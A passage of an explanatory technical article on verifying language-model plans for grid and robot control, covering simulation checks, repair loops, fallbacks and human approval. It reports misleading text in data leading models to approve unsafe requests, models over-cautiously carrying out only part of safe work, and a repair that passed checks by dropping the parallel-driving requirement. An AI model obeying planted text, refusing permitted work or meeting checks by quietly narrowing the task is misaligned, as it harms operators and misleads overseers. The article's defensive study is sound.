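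Adding a safety margin by lowering the voltage limit by 0.5% reduced the 42% to 13%, but the check then rejected 51% of the safe requests. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so a margin would reject a much smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation.

Independent measurements worked better. Xia's improved check takes readings from four customers' electricity meters and adds the voltage rise that the simulation predicts. If a meter reads 4.1% above nominal and the simulation predicts a further rise of 1.2 percentage points, the check rejects the request, whatever the solar units report. If the request passes, the check carries out a quarter or half of it and compares the measured rise with the predicted one. It approved 3% of unsafe requests under the attack and 12% with the wrong phase records, and it rejected 22% of safe ones. Phase errors are harder to catch because the meters'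 phase labels come from the same records.

Unlike Rafy, Xia also tested language models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decided on requests themselves and had tools to run the simulation and read meters. They usually read the meters without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under the attack led to a violation. When the phase records were wrong, 5 of 69 did, and applying the improved check to the same decisions reduced the 5 violations to 1.

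Because the models were cautious, they carried out only 68% to 76% of the extra export that was safe. A simple program that trusted all its data carried out 96% when combined with the improved check. The models' caution was also unreliable. Misleading text in the data led Haiku and Sonnet to approve in full three unsafe requests that the check would have blocked.

A simulation can also leave out a quantity. DC power flow, for example, does not represent voltage or reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage. In the final report on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), an expert panel found many interacting causes, including gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. A check like TwinGridShield's cannot test for these control gaps.

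Even an accurate prediction is valid only for the state it started from. In its *Interim Report* (2006) on the European grid disturbance of 4 November 2006, UCTE, the predecessor of ENTSO-E, describes a planned line disconnection in Germany. The grid operators involved had prepared for it on 5 November, but one of them, E.ON Netz, changed the time, told the others very late and did not check that the grid would be secure at the new time. E.ON Netz also paid no particular attention to the protection devices on another, heavily loaded line, which were set differently at the line's two ends. A simulation that stored only one setting for that line could have used the wrong limit.

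### Checks that follow rules instead of equations

Designers write rules for household robots because the robots' tasks can't be described by a few equations. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250 lines of ordinary code to track a few facts, such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found it and have an empty hand. The software goes through the plan in order, updates the facts after each action and stops at the first action whose preconditions don't hold.

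In tests with four language models on 38 household tasks, this check blocked 206 impossible actions. The share of steps that the household simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. It rose by 1.6 to 8.1 points for three planners with more structure, but those gains could be due to chance. Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds.

Checking preconditions shows whether an action is possible, but not whether its result is safe. The check also catches a missing step only if a later step depends on it. A plan that takes a potato from the fridge without opening the door fails, but a plan that leaves the door open at the end passes. The check would likewise miss an omitted command for G4, because no other command in the generator plan requires G4 to have changed its output first. Bui and colleagues report that two rival planners wrote valid plans that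 covered only 61% to 77% of the objects their tasks involved.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, start one stage earlier, with the request itself. In their system, SafeGate, a language model first lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person being served. Software matches each hazard to a library of prevention rules, and then fixed logic accepts the request, rejects it or asks for more information. An accepted request gets a *task safety contract*, which has three kinds of condition. For a power grid, they might be:

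- *Invariants* must hold in every state: no line exceeds its rating.
- *Guards* must hold before a particular action: line 2 is in service before anyone opens line 1.
- *Abort conditions* stop everything: the grid's frequency falls below a set value.

Before the robot moves, software steps through the whole plan and tests every predicted state against the conditions in the contract. It tests those conditions again while the robot works.

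Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models that received only instructions. The benchmark had 230 tasks, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |

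These numbers cover only the decision to accept a request. For the contracts and the plan check, the paper reports qualitative results from a real robot. The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves. It has 100 unsafe tasks, so a system with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3% could still accept none of them.

SafeGate's decision logic accepts a request unless a rule gives a reason to reject it or ask a question. The rules work from the language model's list of hazards and unknowns, so they can't respond to a hazard that the model leaves off the list.

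### Checking several steps ahead

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, come closest to checking a full generator plan. One of their test problems is *unit commitment*, the task of deciding which generators should run at each step of a schedule. A conventional solver can do this reliably but slowly. In their method, a language model drafts the next few steps, and software simulates them and discards everything from the first step that breaks a constraint. Of what remains, it accepts the longest opening stretch that satisfies

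g + V(s′) ≤ V(s) + τ|V(s)|

Here g is the cost of the accepted steps, V estimates the remaining cost from a given state, s and s′ are the states before and after those steps, and τ is a tolerance. If the estimated remaining cost before the steps is £100,000 and τ is 0.15, the steps pass if their cost plus the estimated cost remaining after them is at most £115,000. If no steps pass, the solver chooses the next step.

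In 50 runs of 48 steps each, with the small open model Qwen3-8B writing the drafts, the method was on average 2.96 times as fast as calling the solver at every step. A few very large gains pull this average up, and the total time for all 50 runs fell by a factor of only 2.02. Drafts that kept the current generators running gave a factor of 1.79, so the language model added only a little speed. The schedules made from Qwen3-8B's drafts cost 2.1% more than the solver's and broke no constraints. On a separate battery-control problem, Gemma-4-12B broke a constraint in 98% of runs when software carried out its plans directly, and in none with the check.

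The guarantee requires a trusted solver that can always find a feasible action. When such a solver exists, the language model mainly adds speed. A designer who wants a language model because there is no such solver can't rely on the guarantee.

The method's treatment of unlisted generators is useful more widely. The model lists only the generators to switch on or off, and the simulation also includes the others, which stay as they are. If the model fails to start a generator needed for the evening peak, the simulated schedule runs short of capacity then, and a check that counts meeting demand as a constraint discards the plan from that point on.

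### The command that nobody wrote

TwinGridShield, by contrast, tests one command against one snapshot. When the faulty generator plan leaves out G4, TwinGridShield has no G4 command to test.

Checking the other commands doesn't reveal the gap either. Supply must equal demand in a power-flow simulation, so the software lets one generator, called the *slack generator*, make up any difference. In this example, the slack generator is G6, which has a limit of 120 MW. All six generators start at 80 MW, and demand is still 480 MW. Raising G1 alone to 90 MW lowers G6 to 70 MW in the simulation, so the command passes. The commands for G2, G3 and G5 pass in the same way, but none of these checks tests whether the plan can meet the coming demand of 540 MW.

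Testing each command against the future demand causes the opposite error. With G1 at 90 MW and G2 to G5 still at 80 MW, G6 would have to produce 130 MW, which is over its limit, so the check would reject a command that belongs to a good plan.

Commands that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. Suppose G1 and G2 feed the same line, which is rated for 200 MW and carries 160 MW. A new plan raises both to 110 MW and explicitly holds the other four at 80 MW, so it covers all six generators and supplies exactly 540 MW. Raising either generator alone would bring the line to 190 MW, which is within its rating, but raising both brings it to 220 MW and overloads it.

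*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, also warns that enforcement can block individual unsafe actions without ensuring that the whole task is safe.

Joining plans that have each passed a check raises the same difficulty, because the combination may break a rule that each plan follows on its own. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), separate parts of the system write a plan for each safety rule. The system then uses the approved plans to write a new one, rather than simply joining them, and checks it against all the rules.

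A method that needs less computation is to check commands one at a time and record what earlier ones have reserved. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) do this for teams of robots in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*. Their software compares each proposal with the other robots' commitments, reserved equipment and task order before accepting it. On the grid, the record would show that 30 MW of the line's spare capacity was already reserved for G1, so G2's command would fail the check. The check would not catch G4's missing command unless a rule required one.

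Default rules also undermine TwinGridShield's guarantee, which rests on a second assumption that the equipment carries out only released commands. If G4 drops to zero because no command arrives, the state of the grid changes without a released command.

### Simulating the whole plan

The remedy is to simulate what every unit will do, whether or not the plan mentions it. Let U be the registry, V the set of units with a usable command, P(u) the command for unit u, and d(u) its default action. The simulation should then use

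a\*(u) = P(u) if u is in both U and V

a\*(u) = d(u) if u is in U but not in V

and software should release the plan only if f̂(x, a\*) is in S. For the plan without G4, with demand at 540 MW and G6 as the slack generator, the result depends on the default:

| G4's assumed behaviour | G6's output in the simulation | Within G6's limit of 120 MW? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds at 80 MW | 100 MW | Yes |
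| Moves to a preset 40 MW | 140 MW | No |
| Drops to zero | 180 MW | No |

The plan passes a simulation that assumes G4 will hold its output, but it leaves the grid 90 MW short if G4 actually drops to zero. If the designer isn't sure of the default, software can simulate each possibility and release the plan only if it passes every simulation.

In the first row, the plan sets G6, the slack generator, to 90 MW, but G6 produces 100 MW in the simulation because it covers the missing 10 MW. Software should compare the slack generator's simulated output with its command and report any difference. It should also run the completeness check, which identifies G4 as the cause even when the predicted state is within every limit.

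One snapshot may not be enough, because some defaults take effect late. If G4 holds its output for two minutes without a command and then shuts down, the plan would pass a simulation that covers only the first minute. The simulation therefore has to run at least until the next plan can take effect, and preferably longer in case that plan is late.

The order of the commands can also matter. Suppose G1 is at 110 MW and G2 at 80 MW on their shared 200 MW line, and a plan swaps the two outputs. The line carries 190 MW before and after the swap. If G2 rises before G1 falls, the line carries 220 MW in between.

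*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines both levels of checking for software agents. It verifies the whole plan before the first action, then enforces it step by step. Its agents broke none of the specified policies and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives, so checking whole plans need not make an agent less useful.

Commands can also arrive in any order or get lost. Six commands that may or may not have taken effect give 2⁶ = 64 possible states, which would take about 12 milliseconds to check at TwinGridShield's speed. Sixteen commands give 65,536 states, which would take about 12 seconds, and checking every state for 1,000 commands is impossible. If the receiving system carries out the commands in a fixed order and waits for each to finish before starting the next, it passes through only 1,001 states for 1,000 commands.

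## Repairing, rejecting or replacing a faulty plan

When the completeness check rejects the generator plan that names G7 and omits G4, demand is still rising to 540 MW, so the grid needs another plan soon. Software can ask the model again, use the sound part of the plan, or get a plan from another source. Each option takes time and can introduce a new fault.

### Five responses to a failed check

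| Response | What it costs in time | New fault it can introduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask again from scratch | A whole new plan | The new plan omits a different unit |
| Return the list of errors | A whole new plan and a longer prompt | The model fixes the listed error and breaks something else |
| Request only the missing units | A few tokens | The new command arrives late or doesn't fit the others |
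| Carry out the valid part | Almost nothing | Units without commands follow their default rules |
| Reject everything | Almost nothing | The old commands no longer match demand |

Rewriting a long plan takes much longer than writing one missing entry. If an entry takes 15 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, a plan for 1,000 generators takes 150 seconds, so a controller that plans every five minutes has no time for a second retry. One missing entry takes 0.15 seconds, not counting any reasoning.

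A request to correct only G4's setpoint has to include the five accepted setpoints and the required total. In this case only 90 MW fits, and ordinary code could find it by subtraction. But if the model had left the other five at 80 MW each, G4 would need 140 MW, which is over its 120 MW limit, so the repair would have to change setpoints that passed the check.

Software can apply a partial correction as a JSON patch. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) describes this as an ordered sequence of operations, each of which replaces, adds or removes the element at a given path. To repair the generator plan, a patch would remove `/setpoints/5` (the entry for G7, since positions count from 0) and add an entry for G4. Because `/setpoints/5` refers to a position in the list, it may point to another generator or to nothing if an earlier correction has shortened the list. In the form with one field per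 generator, the path contains the generator's name instead, as in `/G4`.

Late commands are a problem when software carries out the valid part of a plan first and sends the rest afterwards. If G4 holds at 80 MW, automatic controls raise the other generators to cover the missing 10 MW. When G4's command arrives half a minute later, the grid has 10 MW too much until those controls lower the other generators. This surplus is harmless on most grids, but the same delay could make two robots collide while swapping bays. Each command should have an expiry time, and software should simulate the merged plan from a fresh snapshot of the system before it releases the late part.

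Whether it is better to carry out the valid part of a plan or reject the whole plan depends on the default rule and the share of units missing, as the generator shortfalls showed. A compromise is to release only the commands for units that share no limit with a missing unit. This would release nothing on the six-generator grid, because all its units share one total. But it could keep one factory running while software repairs the plan for another.

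### Silent retries and error messages

The simplest retry prompts the model again without identifying its mistake. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such retries in games where a model searches for a hidden maximum with a limited number of queries. In one game, the model could query only points next to those it had already visited, but it sometimes chose others. The software discarded the invalid query and prompted the model again, up to 20 times per game. If errors continued, it sent the model an explanation of the problem, up to five more times.

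The researchers found silent retries more effective than error messages, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. The researchers give no figures for this. Their procedure also sent error messages only after silent retries had failed, so the messages may have been used on the hardest cases. Silent retries need some randomness, because at a temperature of 0 a model would usually write the same faulty plan again. Most of these models ran at 0.7.

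Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, provide the figures that this observation lacks, although they did not test silent retries. Two small models played 50 short text adventures. Each answer was a JSON plan of up to four commands, and each model had four attempts per game. After a failed plan, the model received one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
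| --- | --- | --- |
| The original error message | 14 | 8 |
| The rejected command and its place in the plan | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus permitted commands, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open. The original message reported only that command 1 was not admissible. The fuller versions listed 12 commands that would work at that point, and the model's next plan won the game. Listing the permitted commands accounted for nearly all the gain, and the choice between prose and named fields made no clear difference. On 15 of the games, neither model won more often with eight attempts than with four when given only the original message.

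A list of up to 12 commands probably reveals much of the answer in a game that takes two steps to win. Revealing this much is an advantage for a control plan, because the completeness check also contains much of the answer. The check can report that G7 is not in the registry and that G4 has no command, instead of just reporting that the plan is invalid.

The two papers' findings are compatible because a bare error message adds little information, while naming the missing units gives the model new information. Including the rejected plan in the prompt may even encourage the model to copy it.

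Feedback can't repair a fault that the check doesn't detect. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. Qwen2.5-Coder's first answers all passed the visible tests, but one failed the hidden tests, and the loop didn't correct it because it had passed its visible test. A check that only counted entries would likewise never send the generator plan back.

### Repairs that move the fault

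A plan is harder to repair when its commands interact. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with railway puzzles. The model sees a picture of a board and adds pieces of track, and then all the cars move at once. The layout works only if every car reaches the engine in the right order without a collision. The model must submit the whole layout before any car moves, as with a generator plan.

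GPT-6.1 Terra solved 22.8% of 180 puzzles at the first attempt. Its success within five attempts depended only slightly on the feedback:

| After each failure, the model received | Solved within five attempts |
| --- | --- |
| A fresh start with no history | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it had failed | 36.1% |
| The type of error and the cells involved | 35.4% |
| Three pictures of the failed run | 39.6% |

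The pictures helped the model find the fault. Of 417 first revisions, 175 removed the fault that the pictures showed, compared with 70 when the model started again. But only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle, because the other 132 failed somewhere else. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle for each method, starting again solved 40.6% of puzzles and revising with pictures solved 39.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

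The detailed tests covered only this model, and a stronger one may repair better. In a harder set, GPT-6.1 Sol eventually solved 41.7% of the puzzles it first got wrong, while GPT-6.1 Terra solved 5.0%. Failures also rose sharply with the number of track cells that several cars had to share.

A missing generator is closer to the text adventures, because the check can show what to add. For an overloaded line, the check can show where the overload is, but lowering one generator's output means raising another's, which may overload a different line. This makes it closer to the railway puzzles. Returning errors therefore seems more promising for omissions and invented identifiers than for faults that only a simulation reveals, where a fresh attempt may work just as well.

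A repair can also pass every check by dropping part of the task. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), the user asked for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After reports of a collision, the models sometimes sent one truck after the other. The new plan was safe and the control software accepted it, but it no longer met the request. These cases counted as failures in the study. Software could have caught them only if it had checked that the trucks drove in parallel.

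Code can make some repairs without calling the model again. The robot planner in *GAVEL* (2026) first applies corrections that follow from its description of each action. If a robot tries to take an object from a closed container, for example, the software inserts the steps of going to the container and opening it. It keeps a record of the plans it has already considered, so two corrections can't keep undoing each other, and it returns only the unsolved problems to the model. On the grid, code can safely delete the entry for G7. It should not invent a setpoint for G4 unless the other commands leave only one possible value.

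Keeping the sound part of an answer also saves tokens. *Solvita* (2026) compares small patches with complete rewrites on programming contest problems, each with up to eight rounds. Patches used far fewer tokens. They also scored higher on one benchmark, with 82.4 against 75.8 for GPT-5.4 and 80.6 against 73.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. Patching suits programs better than generator plans, though, because a patch that arrives a minute late still fits the program.

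Any repair loop for a control system has to run on a simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that changes a simulated grid, recalculates the power flows and tries again until no limit is broken or the agent runs out of rounds. In one example, it disconnected a line, found the voltage too high at two points, and turned down some generators. On a real grid, customers would have received that high voltage until the agent corrected it.

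### Taking the list away from the model

Another approach is to have code go through the registry and call on the model only for the decisions, so the model doesn't have to produce a complete list.

Software can divide 1,000 generators into 20 batches of 50 and request a plan for each. If the model omits each unit independently with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that the first attempt includes every unit is 36.8% with or without batches. But on average only about one of the 20 batches fails, and software can request that batch again, while a single long plan would need an average of 2.7 complete attempts. Batches should also reduce the omission rate, since the cheaper models that Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested almost never omitted items from lists of 200 or fewer.

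Making one model call per unit goes further. The loop includes G4 even if the model would have left it out of a full plan, and a unit can be missing only if its call fails, which software can detect. However, separate calls don't coordinate their changes. Suppose the grid is 60 MW short and there are six generators, each with a limit of 120 MW. If every call is given the full shortage, each could reasonably raise its own generator by 40 MW, bringing the total to 720 MW instead of 540 MW. Code therefore has to divide the 60 MW among the generators before making the calls, or check the total afterwards.

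The model can also write rules for groups, such as "raise every gas generator by 10 MW and hold the rest". Code then applies the rule to every member in the registry, and "hold the rest" ensures that every unit gets a command. HIVE's unit ranges are a version of this, although HIVE doesn't require a rule for the remaining units. A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong entry. If the model writes "lower" instead of "raise" and all six generators burn gas, the grid ends up 120 MW short.

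In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a system divides transmission power among several communication channels. The language model sets only the priority of each channel, as a weight. Software changes negative weights to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, and a conventional algorithm then calculates the power levels. The algorithm enforces the power limit regardless of what the model writes. If the model fails or returns the wrong number of weights, the system keeps the last valid ones.

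The same idea makes an omission much less harmful on the grid. Suppose the model's weights determine how six generators share the extra 60 MW, and software treats a missing weight as zero. If the model gives equal weights to five generators and omits G4, each of the five rises by 12 MW to 92 MW, G4 stays at 80 MW, and the total is still 540 MW.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, rates a related design as the best trade-off between guarantees and capability. In that design, a certified controller runs the process, and the model only adjusts the controller's parameters within fixed bounds.

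### A solver that completes the plan

*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour to unit commitment. A conventional solver branches by considering a generator switched on in some hour, then switched off, and discards each branch that can't lead to a better schedule than the best found so far. Six generators over 24 hours give 144 on/off decisions and 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, and real grids have hundreds of generators.

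The model's job is to fix the obvious decisions in advance:

1. The model, GPT-4o in these tests, receives the generators' characteristics, the hourly demand and, if available, schedules from past days with similar demand.
2. It returns a short list of entries (t, g, u). For example, (18, G4, 1) means that G4 must be on in hour 18. A cap limits how many generators it may fix in each hour, and the prompt tells it to fix fewer when it is unsure.
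3. Software can check that the generators are still able to meet demand, and request a new list if they aren't.
4. The solver accepts the fixed decisions and makes all the others, subject to every original constraint.
5. Software can check the finished schedule again and, if it finds a violation, send the model a summary and ask for another list.

Let F be the set of schedules that satisfy every constraint, and M the set of decisions that the model has fixed, with values ū. The solver then searches

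F_M = {x in F : u(g, t) = ū(g, t) for every (g, t) in M}

Every member of F_M is also a member of F, so any schedule the solver returns obeys the original constraints. If f(x) is the cost of a schedule, then

min f over F ≤ min f over F_M

because the cheapest schedule in a smaller set can't be cheaper than the cheapest in the larger one. A bad choice by the model can therefore raise the cost or leave no schedule at all, but it can't produce one that breaks a constraint.

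In this design, if the model's output omits G4, the solver still determines when G4 runs and is only somewhat slower. The guarantee still depends on the solver's data. A generator missing from the registry gets no schedule, and the solver's DC power flow ignores voltage.

If the model fixes too many decisions, the solver reports that no schedule exists. For example, suppose the model switches off G4 and G5 in an hour with a demand of 540 MW. The other four generators can produce at most 480 MW, so F_M is empty. Software can then delete the model's list and solve the original problem, if there is time.

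The results for one day on a standard 73-bus test grid show how much depends on which decisions the model fixes:

| Decisions fixed in advance | Solver time | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,149 seconds | – |
| About 10%, chosen at random | 3,005 seconds | 6.1% |
| About 10%, chosen by GPT-4o | 178 seconds | Under 0.3% |

Random choices slowed the search and made the schedule more expensive, so a smaller problem is not always easier to solve. With GPT-4o's help, the solver finished each of the 365 daily problems within 300 seconds, while many took more than 1,500 seconds without it.

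A language model may not be necessary for this. Copying decisions from the most similar past days, without a model, cut the average time on the 73-bus grid to 558 seconds. On the largest test grid, the two methods took similar times, 112 seconds with GPT-4o and 131 without. GPT-4o's clearer advantage is that it can work without past schedules. Without them, it reduced the time on the 73-bus grid to 189 seconds but raised the cost by 2.2%. The extra cost was between 3.0% and 3.8% when the researchers changed the demand by 20% to 40%. All these times exclude the call to the model, which could take longer than the time saved on small problems. On the 57-bus grid, the solver saved only 2.4 seconds.

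### When the model writes the problem

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) uses GPT-4 to set up the scheduling problem rather than to write commands for the generators. An operator describes the generators, the demand and the rules in ordinary language. GPT-4 turns the description into a table of parameters and then into code for a solver, which computes the schedule.

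The model can now omit a constraint instead of a unit. If it leaves out how fast generators can change their output, the solver will optimize a schedule for generators without that limit, which the real ones may be unable to follow. A validation step therefore checks the table's list sizes, units of measurement and permitted ranges before anything runs. It also looks for contradictions, such as a minimum output above the maximum, and for missing parts of the problem, such as the rules for reserve capacity. When it finds a fault, the model receives a specific description and corrects the fault. After solving, software compares the schedule with the original request. The loop stops after five rounds.

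Hu and colleagues report success on all their test scenarios, which had between 3 and 100 generators. They don't report how many omissions the validation step caught or how many rounds the repairs took. The test problems were automatically generated standard cases, so the designers knew which constraints to expect. An unusual rule in an operator's description, such as a ban on running two particular units together, is easier to catch if the designer has listed that type of rule in advance. This is the same completeness check, made against a list of required constraints instead of a registry of units.

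### How many attempts fit before the deadline

Retries help only if they finish in time. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) measured 27 calls to a model that sets scheduling rules for computing tasks in autonomous vehicles. The average call took 3.0 seconds, and one in twenty took longer than about 4.3 seconds. The system makes its other decisions much faster, so the model only adjusts the rules occasionally and never handles a task itself.

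A designer should plan with the slow calls. Let D be the time until the commands must go out, F the time needed to prepare the fallback, and c the time for a slow attempt with its checks. The number of attempts that fit is then

k = ⌊(D − F) / c⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 240 seconds available, 20 for the fallback and 70 for a slow attempt, the model gets three attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of taking longer than planned, the chance that at least one of the three does is 14%.

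Three repair attempts may be enough. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran four programming tools and a simple baseline with up to ten repairs each, using three low-cost models. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain. With the baseline, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 267%, the second by a further 92% and the fifth by only 6%. Gains inevitably shrink to some extent, because the easy tasks succeed first and the hard ones remain.

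Retries would be very effective if they failed independently. In the earlier 16-unit example, where about 4.6 plans a day are incomplete, two incomplete plans in a row would occur about once every two weeks, and three in a row about once every 2.4 years. But if the model always drops the last unit in the prompt, or a sensor reading is missing, the retries will fail together. Shuffling the registry before each retry deals with the first cause, but more retries won't help when a reading is missing.

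Some systems allow very few repair attempts. *StepCache* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier answers, makes at most one more when corrected JSON still has a parsing error or a missing key.

### Choosing the fallback

Software should prepare the fallback before it calls the model, so that a call that never returns can't delay it. Four kinds are common:

| Fallback | When it works well | How it can fail |
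| --- | --- | --- |
| Last accepted plan | Conditions change slowly | Demand or the registry has changed since |
| Conventional controller | A reliable one already exists | It can't do the task that the model was added for |
| Safe state | Stopping is safe for this process | Many units stop at once, or stopping needs power |
| Human operator | There are minutes to spare | The operator is busy or out of practice |

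The last accepted plan needs to be checked again before it is reused, because it passed under earlier conditions. On the six-generator grid, it would leave the 60 MW shortfall. A conventional program that divides demand equally among the generators in the registry would set all six to 90 MW, as the model should have done. If a few lines of code can do the whole job, the designer should consider whether the model is needed.

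A system for restoring power after an outage, in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), has a more elaborate fallback. If the model returns nothing, writes invalid JSON or chooses an action outside the permitted set, software builds its own plans from that set. When the model fails to choose between plans, software picks the one with the highest score

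S = λ₁L + λ₂N − λ₃V − λ₄I

Here L is the demand restored, weighted by importance, N is the number of critical customers restored, V is the voltage violations, I is the overloaded lines, and each λ is a weight the designer chooses. A plan that restores many customers could score highest despite overloading a line, since the violation only lowers its score. The system therefore runs a full power-flow check on the final action, and a fallback needs the same checks as the plan it replaces.

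*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) falls back on a conventional controller. Its planner, a decision transformer rather than a language model, proposes changes in generation. Software then predicts the flow on each line and simulates the grid's frequency. If a flow or the frequency breaks a limit, the conventional controller takes over for that step. The paper argues that performance can then be no worse than current industry practice. This holds only if the conventional controller can cope with the state in which the planner's earlier actions have left the grid, such as one with no generator held in reserve.

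Switching back and forth between the model and the fallback can cause trouble even when both are good controllers. Suppose the model prefers G1 at 110 MW and G2 at 70 MW, and the fallback sets both to 90 MW. If the model's plans alternately pass and fail their checks, both generators move by 20 MW every five minutes. *Large Language Models in the Loop* notes that researchers have hardly analysed the stability of such switching. Requiring several good plans in a row before the model regains control would at least make the switches rarer.

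### The CISA guidance and human approval

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because models can invent plausible but false information.

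"Safety" here means physical safety, and the sentence does not ban language models from industry. The guidance places them mainly in business systems, possibly using data exported from the plant, and lists recommendations to operators among the possible uses of AI at site level. It advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would do. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and ensure that conventional automation or manual control can take over.

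The case for supervised use depends on leaving the safety decision to something other than the language model. In the method by Wang and colleagues, the model influences the schedule, but the solver enforces the constraints. In TwinGridShield and similar systems, a command goes out only if it passes a simulation. Such designs seem compatible with the guidance as long as the model can't change the limits, the registry, the default rules or the fallback. A system that sends a model's setpoints straight to the generators is much harder to defend, because a single omission can push the grid outside its limits.

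The guidance is voluntary and doesn't replace any legal duty. CISA notes that the international AI standards at the time were mostly written for ordinary IT and that each sector has its own safety procedures, so a designer also has to check the current rules for their industry.

Human approval provides less protection when plans arrive quickly. At one plan every five minutes, an operator would approve 96 plans in an eight-hour shift, nearly all of them correct, and people miss many omissions even when they are looking for errors. The guidance warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which would make them a less reliable fallback.

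Approval works better for decisions that come up rarely. An operator could approve the group rules or the controller's parameters once a day and let conventional software apply them every five minutes. The software could request approval only for individual plans that a check has flagged, and show the missing unit by name. If the operator doesn't answer before the deadline, the system should use the fallback instead of the unapproved plan.
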